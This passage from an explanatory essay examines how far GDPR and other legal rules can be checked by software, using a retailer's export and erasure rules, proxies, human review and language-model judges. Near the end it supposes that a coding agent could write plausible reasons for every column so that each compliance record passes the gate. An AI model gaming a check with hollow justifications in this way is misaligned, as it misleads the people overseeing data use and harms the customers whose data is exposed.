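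Balancing tests add a second difficulty. Under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, a company may use personal data for its legitimate interests unless the interests or rights of the person concerned override them. A program could score each interest and compare the totals, but the law doesn't specify the weights or give a complete list of what to score. In the US hardship cases, the more lenient test includes "any other relevant facts and circumstances", so no set of inputs could be complete.

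A duty to take "appropriate" measures also depends on conditions outside the company. Article 32 requires companies to consider the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people when choosing security measures. If researchers break an encryption method, a data store that was secure enough last month may not be now, although nobody has changed it. In a 2023 case about Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a leak does not by itself prove the security measures were inappropriate, although the organisation must prove they were appropriate. A monitor therefore cannot treat any single event in the trace as a breach of Article 32.

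Some clear rules depend on facts that no system records. The copyright exceptions in Witt and colleagues' experiment apply only to copying for particular purposes, and a log seldom shows why someone copied a work. Witt and colleagues list factual indeterminacy among the problems coders cannot overcome in advance. A record can also be false. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that slides past a stop sign on snow and logs a stop because its wheels had stopped turning. At the retailer, R2 depends partly on what the analysts do with the figures after reading them, which the database cannot record.

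Conflicts between legal rules are manageable when the law ranks the rules. Defeasible logic can put an exception above a general rule, but only if someone knows the ranking. The erasure exception for data that a company must legally keep covers only duties under EU or member state law. Suppose the retailer also operates in the US, and a US law requires it to keep a record that an EU customer wants erased. No legislature has authority to rank the two duties for both jurisdictions. A lawyer has to decide how the retailer should respond, perhaps by finding another exception, reorganising its records or accepting some legal risk, before a program can apply the decision.

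Lastly, a court can change how a provision is understood while its text stays the same. In October 2024 the CJEU ruled in *Lindenapotheke* that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. The GDPR protects health data more strictly than ordinary personal data. If an online shop had labelled these orders as ordinary customer data, the label was wrong, but every check that relied on it kept passing. A program that compares the shop's rules with new amending laws would not have detected the error, because no legislature had amended the provision. Someone therefore also has to follow court decisions and link them to the rules they affect.

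### R5 and the word "necessary"

R5 allows only necessary data to leave the customer table. Its checkable version uses a list:

```
ALWAYS FORALL c, p.
  export(c, p) IMPLIES permitted(c, p)
```

Here export(c, p) means that a job copies column c out of the customer table for purpose p, and permitted(c, p) means that c is on the retailer's list for that purpose. For the analysts' study, the list contains country, order date and order total, the same three columns as the Cedar rule for the export tool.

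Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. To replace "permitted" with "necessary" in the formula, someone would have to compare the export with its alternatives. The list does not show whether a tenth of the customers would be enough, whether the analysts could work with the month of each order instead of the date, or whether weekly totals would answer the manager's question without any records about individuals. The list also stays the same after the analysis ends, when none of the columns is still necessary.

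Experiments can supply evidence about whether personal data is necessary, but they cannot settle the question. Suppose analysts build a model to predict which customers will leave, and it is right 80% of the time without birth dates and 81% with them. The experiment measures the benefit exactly, but it cannot establish whether a gain of one percentage point makes everyone's birth date necessary. The analysts might get the same gain from an age band, which reveals less.

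Authorities can disagree about whether a company may require the data in a single column. The French railway's online shop required ticket buyers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame", partly so that it could address them in messages. The association Mousse complained, and France's data protection authority found no breach. In January 2025 the CJEU held that the title was not objectively indispensable to a contract for train travel, since the company could use a gender-neutral form of address. If "title" had been on a list of permitted columns, a check like R5 would have passed every sale both before and after the judgment.

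A pass therefore shows that the export follows the retailer's latest decision about necessity, but not that the decision is still right. The retailer needs to set a date to review it.

### The argument over hard-coding law

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much law belongs in software. Harry Surden's *variable determinacy thesis* is an influential position in favour of formalisation. As Escher and colleagues summarise it, a program can model an area of law if the people who decide cases have so little discretion that the outcome is predictable. Personal income tax is the usual example. Determinacy is a matter of degree, so a statute may contain some provisions that suit a program and others that don't.

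Escher and colleagues object that laws do not come labelled as determinate, and that 13 of their 15 teams failed on the determinate part. This evidence is compatible with Surden's thesis, which concerns the laws a program could represent, because the failures show how often people represent laws incorrectly. A test with a debtor who owed two kinds of debt would have exposed many of the faulty tools. A company that uses the thesis to choose what to automate still needs such tests for the provisions it considers easy.

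Sources disagree about whether data protection law can be formalised. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language* treats it as tractable, along with tax and financial regulation. In a 2014 article on "privacy by design", the duty to build data protection into systems, Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes argued that the rules are too open and context-dependent for engineers to hard-code, and that the duty should instead shape how an organisation thinks when it designs systems. The GDPR gives both views some support. A program can check whether a store still holds an erased customer's data, but the requirements of necessity and appropriate security are open and context-dependent, as Koops and Leenes describe.

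Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, argues that people have to interpret a written law each time they apply it, so those affected can contest the interpretation. Code fixes one interpretation in advance and applies it before anyone can object. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) adds that code is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements, which lets engineers build in their own interpretation. It cites the attack on The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The flaw that the attacker used would have counted as a feature if the code were the law.

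Supporters of *rules as code*, the movement to publish laws in machine-readable form, reply that someone has to interpret the law for software anyway. Coppola describes the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, as arguing that companies and agencies reach different results because each now interprets the law separately. An official coded version would give everyone the same interpretation, which the public could inspect and criticise. Writing it can also expose defects in the law itself, as the Italian example shows.

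The movement need not claim that code can replace the legal text. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes checking each act of an AI agent against the law. It cites Australian commentators who hold that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, so it pairs coded rules with references to the rest of the law, including court decisions. McBride and Diver, in *Research Study on Computational Law*, place such projects on a spectrum from machine-readable legal documents, through automated analysis of rules during policy development, to laws designed for computers from the start. Hildebrandt's objection seems strongest at the far end, where the code is the final authority.

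How much the retailer should automate depends largely on whom a wrong decision affects. It can reasonably hard-code its own controls on exports, because if the gate mistakenly refuses one, the analysts can complain and someone can correct the rule. But a person should decide before the retailer refuses a customer's erasure request, because if a program mistakenly applies an exception, the customer loses a legal right and may never learn why.

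### What a stricter rule costs

When a program cannot check the legal rule itself, a company can check a *proxy*, a simpler rule that is meant to be stricter. R5's list of columns is a proxy for necessity, and R2 is a proxy for the GDPR's rule on compatible purposes. A proxy is safe if it allows nothing that the law forbids:

```
allowed by the proxy  ⊆  allowed by the law
```

The proxy also blocks some lawful conduct. Suppose the analysts request 100 exports a year, five of them unlawful, and the proxy refuses 25, including those five. The retailer avoids five breaches but loses 20 lawful analyses. It may accept that loss for birth dates but not for a study of product safety.

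Nobody can prove that a proxy is safe if the law it stands in for has open texture. The railway's title column, for example, would have looked harmless on any list. Proxies can also be too lenient. A speeding program with a tolerance of 5 miles an hour flags fewer reasonable drivers but misses some real offences.

Whether a rule is "stricter" also depends on whose position one takes. The poverty line in the bankruptcy tools was strict towards debtors and generous to lenders, because it denied relief that a court might have granted. Escher and colleagues suggest investigating whether encoding tends to make legal standards harsher, since a sharp threshold removes a judge's opportunities to be lenient. A total ban on birth dates in the retailer's analytics store would protect customers' privacy but could stop the retailer from detecting prices that disadvantage older customers.

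People whose lawful work the proxy blocks need a way to appeal. According to Robohub, Surden said at the conference where the speed-limit researchers presented their results that appealing an automated copyright removal should be as easy as the removal itself. If an analyst at the retailer needs one minute to trigger a refusal and three weeks to challenge it, the proxy, rather than the law, in practice determines what work the analyst can do.

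### Sending the question to a person

A gate can also pass the cases it cannot decide to a person. Hartzog and colleagues hold as a general principle that an organisation that automates one part of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement in another, even though this slows the process. For instance, if a program finds the violations, a person should review them before anyone acts.

This works only if the person actually judges. People tend to trust a computer's recommendation even when they suspect that it has malfunctioned (*automation bias*). Lawyers may also struggle to judge code directly. *Catala* (2021) describes a test in which lawyers took a two-hour course on Catala, a language for legal calculations, and were then shown a program with a planted bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of the seven spotted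 the bug. The language's designers found this very encouraging after so little training, but it is a poor rate for a company that needs a reliable check.

Showing a lawyer cases probably works better than showing them code. For R3, the retailer could list a customer with an unpaid invoice, a customer who is suing the company and one who has made two requests, and state what the program would do for each. A lawyer could correct that list without reading a formula. The bankruptcy teams might have caught their most common error this way, because including a person with two debts would have led them to ask how to handle more than one debt.

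The decision should leave a record with reasons, since Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles. For one column under R5, the record might look like this:

```
column:      order_date
purpose:     why customers stop buying
reason:      months alone hide gaps shorter than four weeks
rejected:    weekly totals, which mix new and returning customers
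decided_by:  head of privacy
authority:   GDPR Article 5(1)(c); CJEU, Mousse (2025)
expires:     2027-03-31
```

A gate can check that every field has an entry, that the decider is on the list of approved deciders and that the record's expiry date has not passed. When the record expires, the column is removed from its list until someone makes a new decision.

The gate cannot check whether the reason is good, so a coding agent could write a plausible reason for every column in the table, including the phone numbers, and each record would pass. As with R4, the decider's name must therefore come from the approval system, not from the agent.

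### Language models as judges

A company might ask a language model to judge necessity, since the model can read the reason as well as check that one exists. The 2026 results described earlier, from Code-as-Auditor's small model and GPT-4o mini's judgments about consent, give little support for relying on a language model alone. Both models are far behind the best current ones, which would probably do better.

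Models may also decide cases differently from human judges. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a mock appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had used with US federal judges. The judges' decisions depended on how sympathetic the defendant seemed and only slightly on precedent, while the model followed precedent regardless of the defendant's character. That consistency is useful for applying a settled rule but may be a weakness when the legal standard requires attention to individual circumstances.

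Accuracy figures cannot fully settle the question, because someone has to decide which answers count as correct. For open standards, researchers take those answers from past decisions by regulators or courts, or rely on their own legal judgement. A model trained to agree with France's data protection authority in 2024 would have approved the title column, and a benchmark built from the authority's decisions would have counted that approval as correct.

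When violations are rare, a smaller share of a model's flags are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are unlawful, and a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the lawful ones. It then flags 114 changes, of which 16 are unlawful, or about one in seven. Reviewing only the flagged changes takes far less time than reviewing all 1,000, but reviewers never see the other four unlawful ones.

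The retailer could accept that trade for routine edits, where other checks still apply. New uses of customer data are much rarer and harder to undo, so the retailer can have a person review all of them. To limit automation bias, the reviewer should record a view on each column before seeing the model's objections.
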